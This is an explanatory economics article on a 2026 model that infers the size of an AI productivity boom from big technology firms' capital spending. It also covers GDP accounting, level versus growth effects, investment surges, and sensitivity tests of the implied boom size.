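# AI investment booms and GDP: how boom size, boom probability and AI's share of the economy set the pace of growth

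## What does it mean for AI to raise GDP?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to its yearly growth differ by a factor of several hundred. In one family of models, which focuses on investment, advanced AI arrives as a productivity boom, a sudden, lasting jump in the productivity of one sector. Firms respond with an investment surge, a burst of spending on chips, servers and data centres that fades once they have the equipment they want. Further booms may follow. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) is the fullest example, and it works back from what five US technology firms spend to the size of the boom that would justify that spending.

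### Output, capital and productivity

GDP counts only final output. *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, defines it as everything private industry and government produce, less the goods and services they use up in production. The electricity that a data centre buys is therefore counted only once. GDP also equals household consumption plus private investment, government consumption and investment, and exports minus imports.

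The terms for capital follow the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Fundamental Concepts* (2019). Fixed assets are buildings, equipment and intellectual property that producers use repeatedly for more than a year, and the capital stock is the total value of these assets. Investment adds to the stock, while depreciation reduces it through wear, ordinary obsolescence and accidental damage. The US national accounts have counted software as investment since 1999 and research and development since 2013, so the cost of developing an AI model can enter GDP as investment, as does the cost of the building that houses the servers. Companies report a related figure, capital expenditure (capex), which is their spending on long-lived assets.

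Suppose a small firm rents out computing power. It owns ten servers that cost $100,000 each, so its capital stock is $1 million. After paying for electricity and other supplies, it produces $1.2 million of output a year. The servers lose a quarter of their value each year as they wear out and newer models overtake them. Depreciation is therefore $250,000, and the firm must spend that much merely to keep its stock where it is. This is replacement investment. If the firm spends $350,000 instead, it ends the year with $1.1 million of capital, the equivalent of eleven servers. In symbols, with K for the capital stock, I for investment and δ (delta) for the depreciation rate:

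K(next year) = (1 − δ) × K(this year) + I

Whether the eleventh server is worth having depends on the marginal product of capital, the extra output that one more unit of capital yields when the staff and everything else stay the same. It normally falls as the stock grows, because each additional machine has fewer people to run it. Say that the tenth server adds $41,000 of output a year and an eleventh would add $39,000. A server loses $25,000 of value in a year. If investors also demand a yearly return of 15 percent before they will fund the purchase, the server has to earn them another $15,000. That 15 percent is the required return. The yearly cost comes to $40,000, so the firm buys the tenth server and stops there. (Wachter and Wachter use the same two rates, 25 and 15 percent, for AI equipment.)

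Productivity is output relative to inputs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* distinguishes two measures of it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which a firm can raise by giving its workers more machines. Total factor productivity compares output with labour, capital and other countable inputs combined, so it rises only when a firm produces more from the same inputs. If better software lets the ten servers and the same staff produce 10 percent more, output goes from $1.2 million to $1.32 million and both measures rise by 10 percent. The eleventh server would now add about $43,000 a year, more than its $40,000 cost. The software therefore raises output immediately, and output rises further when the firm buys the extra equipment that the software has made worthwhile.

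### Two routes from spending to GDP

An investment surge enters GDP first as spending and later as production. While a data centre is being built, the construction work and equipment count as investment. Once it is running, the computing services it sells count as output for as long as the equipment lasts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) trace both routes through the US national accounts.

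AI spending adds less to GDP than the headline sums, because statisticians subtract imports. US companies design most of the leading chips, but Asian factories make most of them, and much of the server assembly takes place in Mexico and other countries. Subtracting imports cut technology investment's contribution to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3.

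To examine the production route, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate the costs and revenue of a single modern rack with 72 AI chips. Installing it costs about $4.5 million, including land, building, power and cooling, and the rack itself accounts for roughly two thirds of that. If the whole rack were imported, only about $1.5 million of the spending would be US production. Cloud companies quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack, against running costs of around $0.2 million. At those prices, a rack pays for itself in about a year, and the services it sells are soon worth more than the spending that created it. The estimate assumes that racks are fully used and that customers pay close to the quoted price, but large customers negotiate their own contracts.

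How AI services affect GDP also depends on who buys them. A household's chatbot subscription is final consumption, and a foreign firm's rental of a US server is an export, so both add to GDP directly. When a carmaker rents computing power for its factory, statisticians deduct the rental as an input from the carmaker's output, so GDP rises only if the computing power helps the carmaker produce more. That takes time because firms have to reorganise their work around a new tool, so Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI to appear in the accounts first as spending and only later as productivity.

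The boom models mainly cover the production route. Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector produces with AI capital, such as chips, servers and data centres, and they calculate its annual output from its productivity and its stock of this capital. A data centre adds nothing to output in this calculation until it joins the capital stock. The model does not include the boost that construction gives to employment and demand in the meantime.

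### A higher level or a faster rate

"AI will raise GDP by 5 percent" is a very different claim from "AI will raise GDP growth by 5 percent a year." The first describes what economists call a level effect. Suppose an economy grows by 2.5 percent a year, and AI makes it 5 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, with the gain spread evenly over seven years. That adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, raising it to 3.2 percent. In the eighth year growth returns to 2.5 percent, but the economy stays permanently 5 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The second claim describes a growth effect, which raises the yearly growth rate itself, so the percentage gap between the economy with AI and the economy without it widens every year.

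The most cautious scenario in Wachter and Wachter is a level effect of about this size. Cumulative growth from AI, the percentage by which AI alone raises GDP above its pre-boom level, reaches 5.4 percent over the seven years from 2024 to 2030. That is 0.8 percentage points a year, on top of ordinary growth of roughly 19 percent over the whole period. Jessica Wachter discussed this case on a June 2026 call, recorded in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026). She said that if no further boom came, growth would slow a lot around 2030 and people would call AI a disappointment, even though output would remain higher.

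The two effects can also occur together. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), which collects many published estimates, includes a 2023 projection by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that combines them. They suppose that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive and that such work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives a level gain of 18 percent over ten years. Combined with ordinary productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, this gain would leave output a little under 60 percent higher after 20 years. They then assume that AI also speeds up innovation, adding one percentage point to growth every year, and output nearly doubles over the same period.

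Doubling time, the number of years GDP takes to reach twice its starting level, puts growth rates on a scale that is easier to picture. If GDP grows at a constant rate g, it is (1 + g)^T times its starting level after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 5 percent is 0.05.

| Growth per year | Years for GDP to double |
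|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 28 |
| 5 percent | 14 |
| 7 percent | 10 |
| 15 percent | 5 |

Each of these rates matches a figure in the debate about AI. Wachter and Wachter take 2.5 percent as ordinary US growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider a range topping out at about 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run average growth approaches 7 percent as the AI sector comes to make up nearly the whole economy. The most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has growth of 15 percent in 2030. That working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic.

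The formula holds only while the growth rate is constant, and in a boom model the rate changes. In the example of the 5 percent gain, growth is 3.2 percent for the first seven years, and at that rate the formula gives a doubling time of 22 years. But growth falls back after year seven, so GDP takes 26 years to double, only two years less than without AI. A permanent rise in growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent would shorten the doubling time to 20 years. A few years of fast growth are therefore weak evidence of when GDP will double, unless there is also reason to think that the growth will last or that another boom will follow.

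### The question behind the models

Wachter and Wachter address a question on which economists and AI companies disagree widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. His task-based estimate adds up the savings from the particular work tasks that AI can take over. If GDP rose by 0.71 percent and nothing else changed, an economy growing at 2.5 percent a year would double three or four months sooner. People in the AI industry talk about double-digit growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, at which GDP would double every five to seven years. Moll and Imas themselves think rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

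Wachter and Wachter saw that nobody had worked out what the large sums already being spent on AI implied for growth. Their June 2026 paper begins with the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and, by their estimate, will be about $755 billion in 2026. Firms that expect to at least break even would spend this much only if they believed their equipment had become far more productive. From this, they calculate that AI-sector productivity must have risen by a factor of about 2.7. They then allow for up to two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, and obtain cumulative growth from AI of between 5 and 58 percent by the end of the decade. This result depends on the firms being right about their prospects, because spending reflects what managers believe, and managers can be mistaken.

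The factor of 2.7 applies to the AI sector, which produced only about 3 percent of GDP before the first boom. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that some readers on X had misunderstood the paper on this point. The factor is also not directly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, which refers to the productivity of the whole economy and leaves out the extra output that comes from having more equipment. Even so, a GDP gain of 5 percent in seven years is several times what most task-based calculations imply.

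The authors are sister and brother. Jessica Wachter is a professor of quantitative finance at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and a former chief economist of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Cornerstone Research's *AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics of the AI Transition*, an announcement of the June call. Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72. They had talked about AI for years before he persuaded her to write the paper. It carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of Point72 and that the firm did not check its contents. Still, an investment firm may have money at stake in the companies the paper analyses, and Jessica Wachter admits to being an AI optimist by the standards of many economists. Most of the spending figures come from public company filings, though those for 2027 are the authors' own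 estimates. Readers can test the results by changing the main inputs in a spreadsheet, Wachter's *AI transition calculator*.

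## Why would a jump in AI productivity set off a temporary surge in investment?

A firm that becomes more productive wants more equipment, but only a limited amount. Once it has that equipment, it only needs to replace what wears out. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a permanent gain in productivity therefore leads to a temporary burst of spending. The simplest version of the model has a single boom that nobody foresaw, and firms do not expect another.

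### How much capital firms want

Both the AI sector and the rest of the economy produce according to the same formula, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Y is the sector's output in a year, K is its capital stock and z is its productivity. The capital share α (alpha) measures how strongly output responds to capital, and Wachter and Wachter set it at the conventional one third. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26, while doubling both capital and productivity doubles output. The formula includes labour in z, which therefore rises when workers become more productive or when AI does the work of additional people.

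Capital builds up as it did for the small computing firm in the previous section. Firms keep investing until the marginal product of capital has fallen to the yearly cost of holding it, which is the required return r plus the depreciation rate δ:

α × (z / K)^(1−α) = r + δ

For AI capital, the right-hand side is 15 percent plus 25 percent, or 40 cents a year for each dollar of equipment. The computing firm has $1 million of capital, $1.2 million of output and a capital share of one third, so its marginal product is also 40 cents on the dollar, which satisfies the rule. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the model assumes the companies compete away any profit beyond the required return. A monopolist would stop buying equipment sooner to keep its prices up.

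Solving the rule for K gives the desired capital stock, K*:

K* = z × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

Everything in the brackets is constant, so desired capital is proportional to productivity. If z doubles, firms want twice as much capital, because the marginal product depends only on the ratio of z to K. The higher z raises the marginal product, which returns to 40 cents only when capital has doubled too.

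Only the AI sector experiences booms. Productivity at other firms does not change, so they want the same amount of capital as before and invest only to replace what wears out. They do not benefit from cheaper or better AI services either. Wachter acknowledged on the call that leaving out such spillovers makes the GDP estimates too low.

### One boom in numbers

Wachter and Wachter treat the $155 billion that the five technology firms spent in 2022 as pure replacement investment. At a depreciation rate of 25 percent, that amount maintains a capital stock of $620 billion. A boom then multiplies productivity by 2.69.

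Right after the jump, firms own the same equipment as the day before, but an extra dollar of it now produces 77 cents a year instead of 40. After 25 cents of depreciation, the return is 52 percent, compared with the 15 percent investors require. Buying more equipment therefore remains profitable until the capital stock has also grown by a factor of 2.69, to $1,669 billion. The gap between actual and desired capital is $1,049 billion.

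If nothing slows the firms down, they reach the $1,669 billion of capital they want within a year. At the end of that year, $465 billion of their old equipment is still usable, so they have to buy $1,204 billion. The following year they only have to maintain their capital, and their spending falls to $417 billion, a quarter of the capital's value.

| | Productivity (before = 1) | Capital in use ($bn) | Investment ($bn) | Output ($bn) |
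|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 1 | 620 | 155 | 744 |
| Year of the boom | 2.69 | 620 | 1,204 | 1,439 |
| Following year | 2.69 | 1,669 | 417 | 2,002 |
| Every later year | 2.69 | 1,669 | 417 | 2,002 |

Investment falls by 65 percent after the year of the boom, although productivity has not fallen, because the surge pays for a one-time increase in the capital stock. Wachter said on the June call that the firms were "playing catch up" with a boom that had essentially already occurred. A sharp drop in AI spending would therefore be weak evidence that the technology had failed, since the same drop happens in this example when everything goes as the firms hoped. Investment still settles well above its old level, because maintaining 2.69 times as much equipment costs 2.69 times as much. The sector again invests 21 percent of its output, as it did before the boom.

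The surge is large because a year of normal investment is small compared with the capital stock. AI firms ordinarily replace a quarter of their capital each year, so adding 169 percent to it takes almost seven years' worth of ordinary spending. If AI equipment lasted longer and depreciated at 7 percent a year, the rate the model uses for the rest of the economy, the same boom would raise investment to 25 times its normal level instead of about 8 times.

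### Output rises in two stages

In the year of the boom, capital is still $620 billion and productivity enters the production function with an exponent of two thirds, so output rises by a factor of 2.69^(2/3) = 1.93. Once the new equipment is running, output rises by a further factor of 2.69^(1/3) = 1.39, which brings the total increase to a factor of 2.69. The larger the capital share, the more of the gain comes only after the equipment is running. If the share were one half, output would rise by a factor of only 1.64 at first.

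The 1.93 is also the better number to compare with other research, because it corresponds to a 93 percent rise in the sector's total factor productivity. The more familiar 2.69 refers to z, and output rises by that much only after firms have bought much more capital.

In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter note that the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data, which they consider consistent with the delayed second stage. But the delay can explain only part of this gap. In their model, most of the gain comes before any new equipment arrives, so if the boom occurred before 2024, the AI sector's output should have nearly doubled immediately.

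### From rare disasters to rare booms

The model adapts earlier work on economic catastrophes. In 2006 the economist Robert Barro used the small risk of wars and depressions to explain asset prices, including why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. His model was an endowment economy, in which output arrives each year and nobody decides how much to invest. *Disasters Risk and Business Cycles* (Gourio 2009; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) added production and investment. Following Barro, it assumed that disasters have an average probability of 1.7 percent a year and cause a loss of 43 percent.

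In Gourio's main version, a disaster destroys 43 percent of the capital stock and also lowers productivity z by 43 percent. Desired capital is proportional to productivity, so it falls by as much as actual capital and no gap opens between them. The same disaster in the AI sector would cut capital from $620 billion to $353 billion, which is also how much firms would then want. They would invest $88 billion a year to maintain it, less than before in dollars but still a quarter of the stock. The economy moves straight to its lower level without a period of rebuilding.

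Gourio makes the assumption partly because it is needed to prove the paper's main results, and it fits some disasters better than others. The Second World War destroyed a great deal of capital, whereas Gourio suggests that the Russian Revolution may have done its damage through bad policy and inefficient government. A technological advance more clearly changes productivity without changing capital, since a better AI model does not itself create data centres. If the boom multiplied both capital and productivity by 2.69, the firms would immediately have $1,669 billion of equipment and would invest only the $417 billion needed to maintain it. Wachter and Wachter therefore let the boom raise productivity alone, which produces the surge in investment.

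The idea of a rare boom comes from a 2016 paper by Jerry Tsai and Jessica Wachter. They studied an economy with several sectors, in which rare events could be good as well as bad, to explain why returns differ between groups of shares. Their model was also an endowment economy, so it had no investment surge. The 2026 paper puts their booms into a production model like Gourio's, where investment can collapse merely because people come to think a disaster is more likely. Similarly, in the 2026 model, firms that expect another boom invest more before it arrives.

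### Why the surge takes several years

Companies cannot build a trillion dollars' worth of data centres in a year, and the real figures rise over several years instead of spiking as they do in the worked example. The five firms' capex was $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter put it at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027.

Economists usually explain gradual investment with adjustment costs that rise with the square of the pace. If a firm installs equipment twice as fast, the disruption and overtime cost it four times as much, so it spreads the work over several years. But such a firm still invests most at the beginning, when it is furthest from having the equipment it wants and each addition is most valuable, and then slows down. The technology firms have instead increased their investment over time. Wachter and Wachter suggest that manufacturing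 lead times and power supply may be the reason, and leave how best to model these constraints to future research.

In place of a theory they impose a simple rule. From 2029 onward, firms close one third of the remaining gap each year:

K(next year) = K(this year) + (K* − K(this year)) / 3

In the worked example, closing one third of the gap each year would raise investment from $155 billion to $505 billion in the first year. Investment would then fall to $475 billion, $456 billion and $443 billion, and eventually to $417 billion. After four years the firms would have closed 80 percent of the gap. Because investment slows after the first year, this rule could not have produced the acceleration of 2024 to 2027 either. For those years Wachter and Wachter use actual and projected spending. The choice of one third affects when the capital arrives, and therefore GDP in particular years, but not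 how much capital firms eventually want.

Investment may also have accelerated because productivity rose in several steps rather than all at once. If the same total gain came in four yearly steps of 28 percent, each a surprise, firms that could adjust immediately would invest $329 billion, $421 billion, $540 billion and $691 billion. Investment would therefore rise each year even without adjustment costs. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they compress an event lasting several years into an instant, as Barro did with disasters, and that their simple model does not match the timing. If one jump caused the spending, it should fall once firms have caught up, but there is no obvious reason why a series of smaller advances would stop in 2027.

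### Scarce capital, chips and power

So far the required return has stayed at 15 percent however much the firms invest. Wachter and Wachter call this an "open economy" assumption, meaning that investors around the world will supply any amount of capital at that return. The 15 percent figure is the baseline in a study by the fund manager Vanguard, which considered a range of 10 to 25 percent. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out that because the assumption keeps required returns independent of investment, the size of the surge depends only on the size of the boom.

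It is a strong assumption that the AI sector could fund a surge this big without paying investors a higher return. Investment of $1,204 billion would equal almost a quarter of all US private fixed investment in 2024. In a closed economy, households would have to consume less or other firms would have to invest less to free up that money, and investors would demand a higher return for it. Individual companies have raised money easily. Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 and raised $30 billion of it within days, but that does not show that the whole sector could raise more than a trillion dollars without paying more for it.

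Under the investment rule, a higher required return would reduce investment much more than output. Suppose the boom pushed the required return from 15 to 25 percent, so that a dollar of equipment had to earn 50 cents a year. Firms would then want $1,194 billion of capital, and investment in the year of the boom would be $729 billion, about 40 percent less than with a 15 percent return. Output would still rise by a factor of 2.41 in the end, compared with 2.69, because most of the gain comes directly from productivity. The required return would have to reach 52 percent to prevent any expansion of capital.

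Expensive chips have a similar effect, but firms also pay more for each unit of equipment. If AI equipment became permanently 20 percent more expensive, firms would buy a third less of it in the year of the boom, but their spending would fall by only a fifth. When prices rise, capex figures therefore exaggerate how much capacity firms are adding. There is already some sign of this, as Meta gave higher component prices as a reason for raising its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion in April.

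A shortage of electricity can limit how much equipment firms can run, whatever they are willing to pay. Suppose grid connections allow the AI sector to add only $300 billion to its capital stock in the first year. The marginal product of capital would then still be 59 cents on the dollar, well above its 40-cent cost, so firms would continue to expand in the following years. The surge would be lower and last longer, and firms that already owned working data centres would earn unusually high profits in the meantime.

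Rental prices suggest that firms were still far short of the AI computing capacity they wanted, even allowing for discounts and idle time. At an annual cost of 40 cents per dollar of hardware, a $4.5 million rack of AI chips should rent for about $1.8 million a year plus running costs. Carpinelli and colleagues found quotes of $6.6 million to $10.1 million.

Windfall Trust concludes that if firms cannot get all the computing power they want, their spending probably understates the boom. The same shortage would also delay the GDP gains. On the June call, the interviewer, Teddy Downey, asked Wachter about local opposition to data centres, rising electricity costs and the small number of companies that make memory chips. Wachter replied that the paper's moderate scenario, in which no further boom arrives, already allows for disappointment. But that scenario still assumes that firms obtain all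 the equipment the first boom made worthwhile, which a lasting shortage of power or chips would prevent.

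## How large a productivity boom does AI spending imply?

The worked example started from a boom of 2.69 and calculated how much firms would invest. Wachter and Wachter got the 2.69 figure by reversing that calculation. They added up what five technology firms have spent, or will probably spend, from 2024 to 2027, then solved for the rise in productivity that would earn an adequate return on that spending.

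### Inferring beliefs from spending

Economists call this method revealed preference. They use it to infer what people want or expect from what they choose to pay for. The small computing firm stopped at ten servers because an eleventh would not have earned its yearly cost of $40,000. Suppose it now expands to 27 servers without hiring anyone. At its old productivity, the last server would add about $21,000 a year, less than the $25,000 of value it loses. Unless the owners are willing to lose money, they must believe that productivity has risen. The expansion makes sense if it has risen by a factor of 2.7.

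The technology firms are backing their beliefs about AI with heavy spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of technology companies' spending, puts Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta's combined free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and capex) at $62 billion for the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

The calculation assumes that the last dollar invested just breaks even, covering depreciation and the 15 percent return investors require. If managers expect to earn more than that, they believe in a larger boom. Wachter and Wachter therefore call 2.69 a lower bound in their slides, but four slides later they call it an upper bound. The lower bound applies to the boom managers must expect for the spending to be worthwhile, and the upper bound applies to the true boom, which is smaller if managers are too optimistic.

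### What the five firms spend

The table gives capex in billions of dollars, as it stood in the June 2026 paper.

| | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
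| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had published forecasts. Wachter and Wachter used the midpoint where a company gave a range, and adjusted Oracle's figure because its financial year ends in May. Because Microsoft gives its forecasts only orally, on calls with analysts, Wachter and Wachter extrapolated a range of $155 billion to $195 billion from its quarterly accounts and used the midpoint.

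No company had given a figure for 2027, so the estimates for that year rest on contracts and other commitments. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to use up to seven gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips between them. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres, rose from $93 billion to $197 billion in nine months.

Capex for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. Only a quarter of that comes from annual reports, while 31 percent comes from forecasts for 2026 and 44 percent from the paper's own estimates for 2027.

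### From $2,452 billion to 2.69

Wachter and Wachter assume that the boom occurred just before 2024 and that firms caught up with it in one year. B is the boom size, K₀ is the initial capital stock, δ is the depreciation rate and C is cumulative capex over the four years.

In 2024 the firms want B × K₀ of capital. After a year's depreciation they still have (1 − δ) × K₀, so they buy the difference. In each of the following three years they replace the fraction δ of their enlarged stock. Over the four years they therefore spend

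C = B × K₀ − (1 − δ) × K₀ + 3δ × B × K₀

Dividing by K₀ and solving for B gives

B = (C / K₀ + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ)

The initial capital stock is $620 billion, the amount that $155 billion a year maintains at a depreciation rate of 25 percent. With these numbers,

B = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

and its natural logarithm, ξ, is 0.99.

If the firms had kept spending $155 billion a year, cumulative capex would have been $620 billion and the formula would have given a boom size B of exactly 1, meaning no boom. The estimated boom therefore comes entirely from the $1,832 billion they spend beyond that. Each extra $100 billion adds about 0.09 to B.

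The data contain at least two small errors, which at that rate barely change the boom size. First, Wachter and Wachter use financial years for Microsoft and Oracle up to 2025 but approximate calendar years from 2026. The rows for 2025 and 2026 therefore both leave out about $49 billion that Microsoft spent in the second half of 2025 and $21 billion that Oracle spent between June and November of that year. Including this $70 billion would raise the boom size by 0.06. Second, the paper describes calculating Oracle's 2027 spending by averaging yearly spending of about $68 billion and $85 billion to $95 billion. That gives roughly $79 billion, but the table lists $105 billion. Using the lower figure would reduce the boom size by 0.02.

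The required return does not appear in the formula, although a firm whose investors demand 25 percent will obviously buy less equipment than one whose investors accept 10 percent. It drops out because the calculation compares the same firms before and after the boom. Using the rule for desired capital from the previous section,

K*(after) / K*(before) = [z(after) × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))] / [z(before) × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))] = z(after) / z(before)

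A high required return shrinks both capital stocks by the same proportion, so their ratio is unchanged as long as the required return stays constant. To justify the same expansion, firms would have needed a boom of 3.76 if the required return had risen from 15 to 25 percent, or 2.20 if it had fallen to 10 percent. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has risen, if anything, which would make an estimate of 2.69 too low.

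The factor of 2.69 applies only to the AI sector. Multiplying the sector's pre-boom output of $744 billion by 2.69 adds about $1.3 trillion a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. If the entire US economy of 2022 had grown by the same factor, annual output would have risen by $43 trillion.

### The autumn 2026 figures

Most of the five firms have raised their plans since the paper appeared. At the end of October, Fitzgerald listed 2026 guidance of $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Microsoft's finance chief told analysts to expect about $170 billion for the calendar year. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The midpoints for the four companies total $730 billion, compared with $690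 billion in the June paper.

Oracle's 2026 capex has to be estimated from several reports. The company spent $55.7 billion in the financial year to May 2026, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026), and another $28.5 billion in the next three months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the full year to May 2027, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of its September call with analysts. If it spends the rest evenly over the other three quarters, its 2026 capex comes to about $85 billion, $20 billion more than in the June paper. Customers will repay up to $25 billion of the spending planned for the year to May 2027, but excluding that amount would lower the boom size by only about 0.02.

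The companies have not yet given formal guidance for 2027, although Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) that the investment bank Jefferies put the analysts' consensus for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $1.04 trillion, compared with $985 billion in the June estimates. Adding the unchanged estimate of $105 billion for Oracle brings the 2027 total to $1,145 billion.

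These figures raise cumulative capex to $2,567 billion. The following update is new arithmetic with the published formula and not a result from Wachter and Wachter:

B = (2,567 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.79

The 2027 forecast could be badly wrong. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026. If the five firms spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, the boom size would be 2.49. S&P Global forecasts $1.2 trillion for technology infrastructure in 2027, as quoted in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), which would give 2.85. Jefferies also observed that investors had begun to charge more for lending to companies and for insuring their debt. If that raises the required return, the same spending implies a larger boom.

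### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The implied size of the boom depends more on other assumptions than on the latest spending guidance. The table applies the formula, or a variant of it, to both sets of spending figures. The 2.69 and the 2.22 come from the paper, and the other values are new calculations.

| Change to the calculation | June 2026 figures | Autumn 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
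| None | 2.69 | 2.79 |
| Depreciation of 15 percent | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| Capital tracked year by year | 3.49 | 3.65 |
| Capital tracked year by year, with depreciation of 15 percent | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| xAI and smaller cloud firms included | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| All spending deflated by 10 percent | 2.48 | 2.58 |

A depreciation rate of 25 percent corresponds to equipment that lasts four years, but data centres contain long-lived buildings and power connections as well as chips. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about a third of the cost of an AI campus to buildings and power and two thirds to computing equipment. If the buildings and power connections lose 5 percent of their value a year and the computing equipment loses 20 percent, the average is 15 percent. The firms' $155 billion of spending in 2022 would then have maintained $1,033 billion of capital instead of $620 billion. Later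 spending expands this larger stock by a smaller proportion, so the boom size falls to 2.22.

Wachter and Wachter report this value but keep 2.69 even when they test the lower depreciation rate, because they regard the boom as a real change in productivity that should not depend on accounting conventions. This defence is weak because they used the 25 percent rate to calculate 2.69. If AI capital depreciates at 15 percent, the spending data support a boom of 2.22.

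Company accounts are more consistent with the lower depreciation rate. Alphabet told investors in October that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. Those lives imply average depreciation of between 12 and 16 percent. Oracle said in September that every AI chip contract up for renewal in the previous quarter had been renewed or resold at a 20 percent premium, and most of those chips were at least four years old. But a shortage can make even obsolete chips valuable, so Oracle's experience may not last. Amazon also shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was moving quickly. If AI capital lasted only three years, the boom size would be 2.97.

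The formula puts the whole expansion in 2024 and then deducts three years of depreciation on all the new equipment. But three quarters of the spending falls in 2026 and 2027, so much of the equipment will still be new when the period ends. Tracking the capital stock year by year with the June figures gives $691 billion at the end of 2024, $899 billion at the end of 2025, $1,429 billion at the end of 2026 and $2,162 billion at the end of 2027, which is 3.49 times the initial stock. After a boom of only 2.69, the firms would want $1,669 billion of capital and would have bought almost $500 billion too much, unless they were already building for later booms.

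In their slides, Wachter and Wachter put the boom size at 3.4 to 5.0 if the catch-up comes late in the period. The top of that range is unrealistic because it requires that no equipment wears out. The bottom is close to the year-by-year result. But a late catch-up and slow depreciation move the boom size in opposite directions, and with both changes it is 2.60. The published 2.69 may therefore be about right, even though its formula uses the wrong timing and probably depreciates equipment too quickly.

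The five companies' total excludes other firms building AI data centres, including xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computing power. Microsoft records the rent it pays CoreWeave as an operating cost, not as capex, so adding CoreWeave's chip purchases to the total does not count the same chips twice.

These firms spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect $88 billion in 2026 and $133 billion in 2027, including some spending by two data-centre landlords. Since the firms had almost no AI capital in 2022, nearly all of this spending counts as expansion, which raises the boom size to 2.95. The totals exclude chips that Oracle's customers buy themselves and install in its data centres. At the peak of construction, the equipment there could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle reports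 spending.

The calculation treats a dollar in 2027 as equal to a dollar in 2022. Wachter and Wachter expect cumulative inflation of 8 to 12 percent between 2024 and 2027, which they consider too small to matter. Deflating all the spending by 10 percent gives 2.48. This slightly overcorrects, because the earlier spending needs less adjustment.

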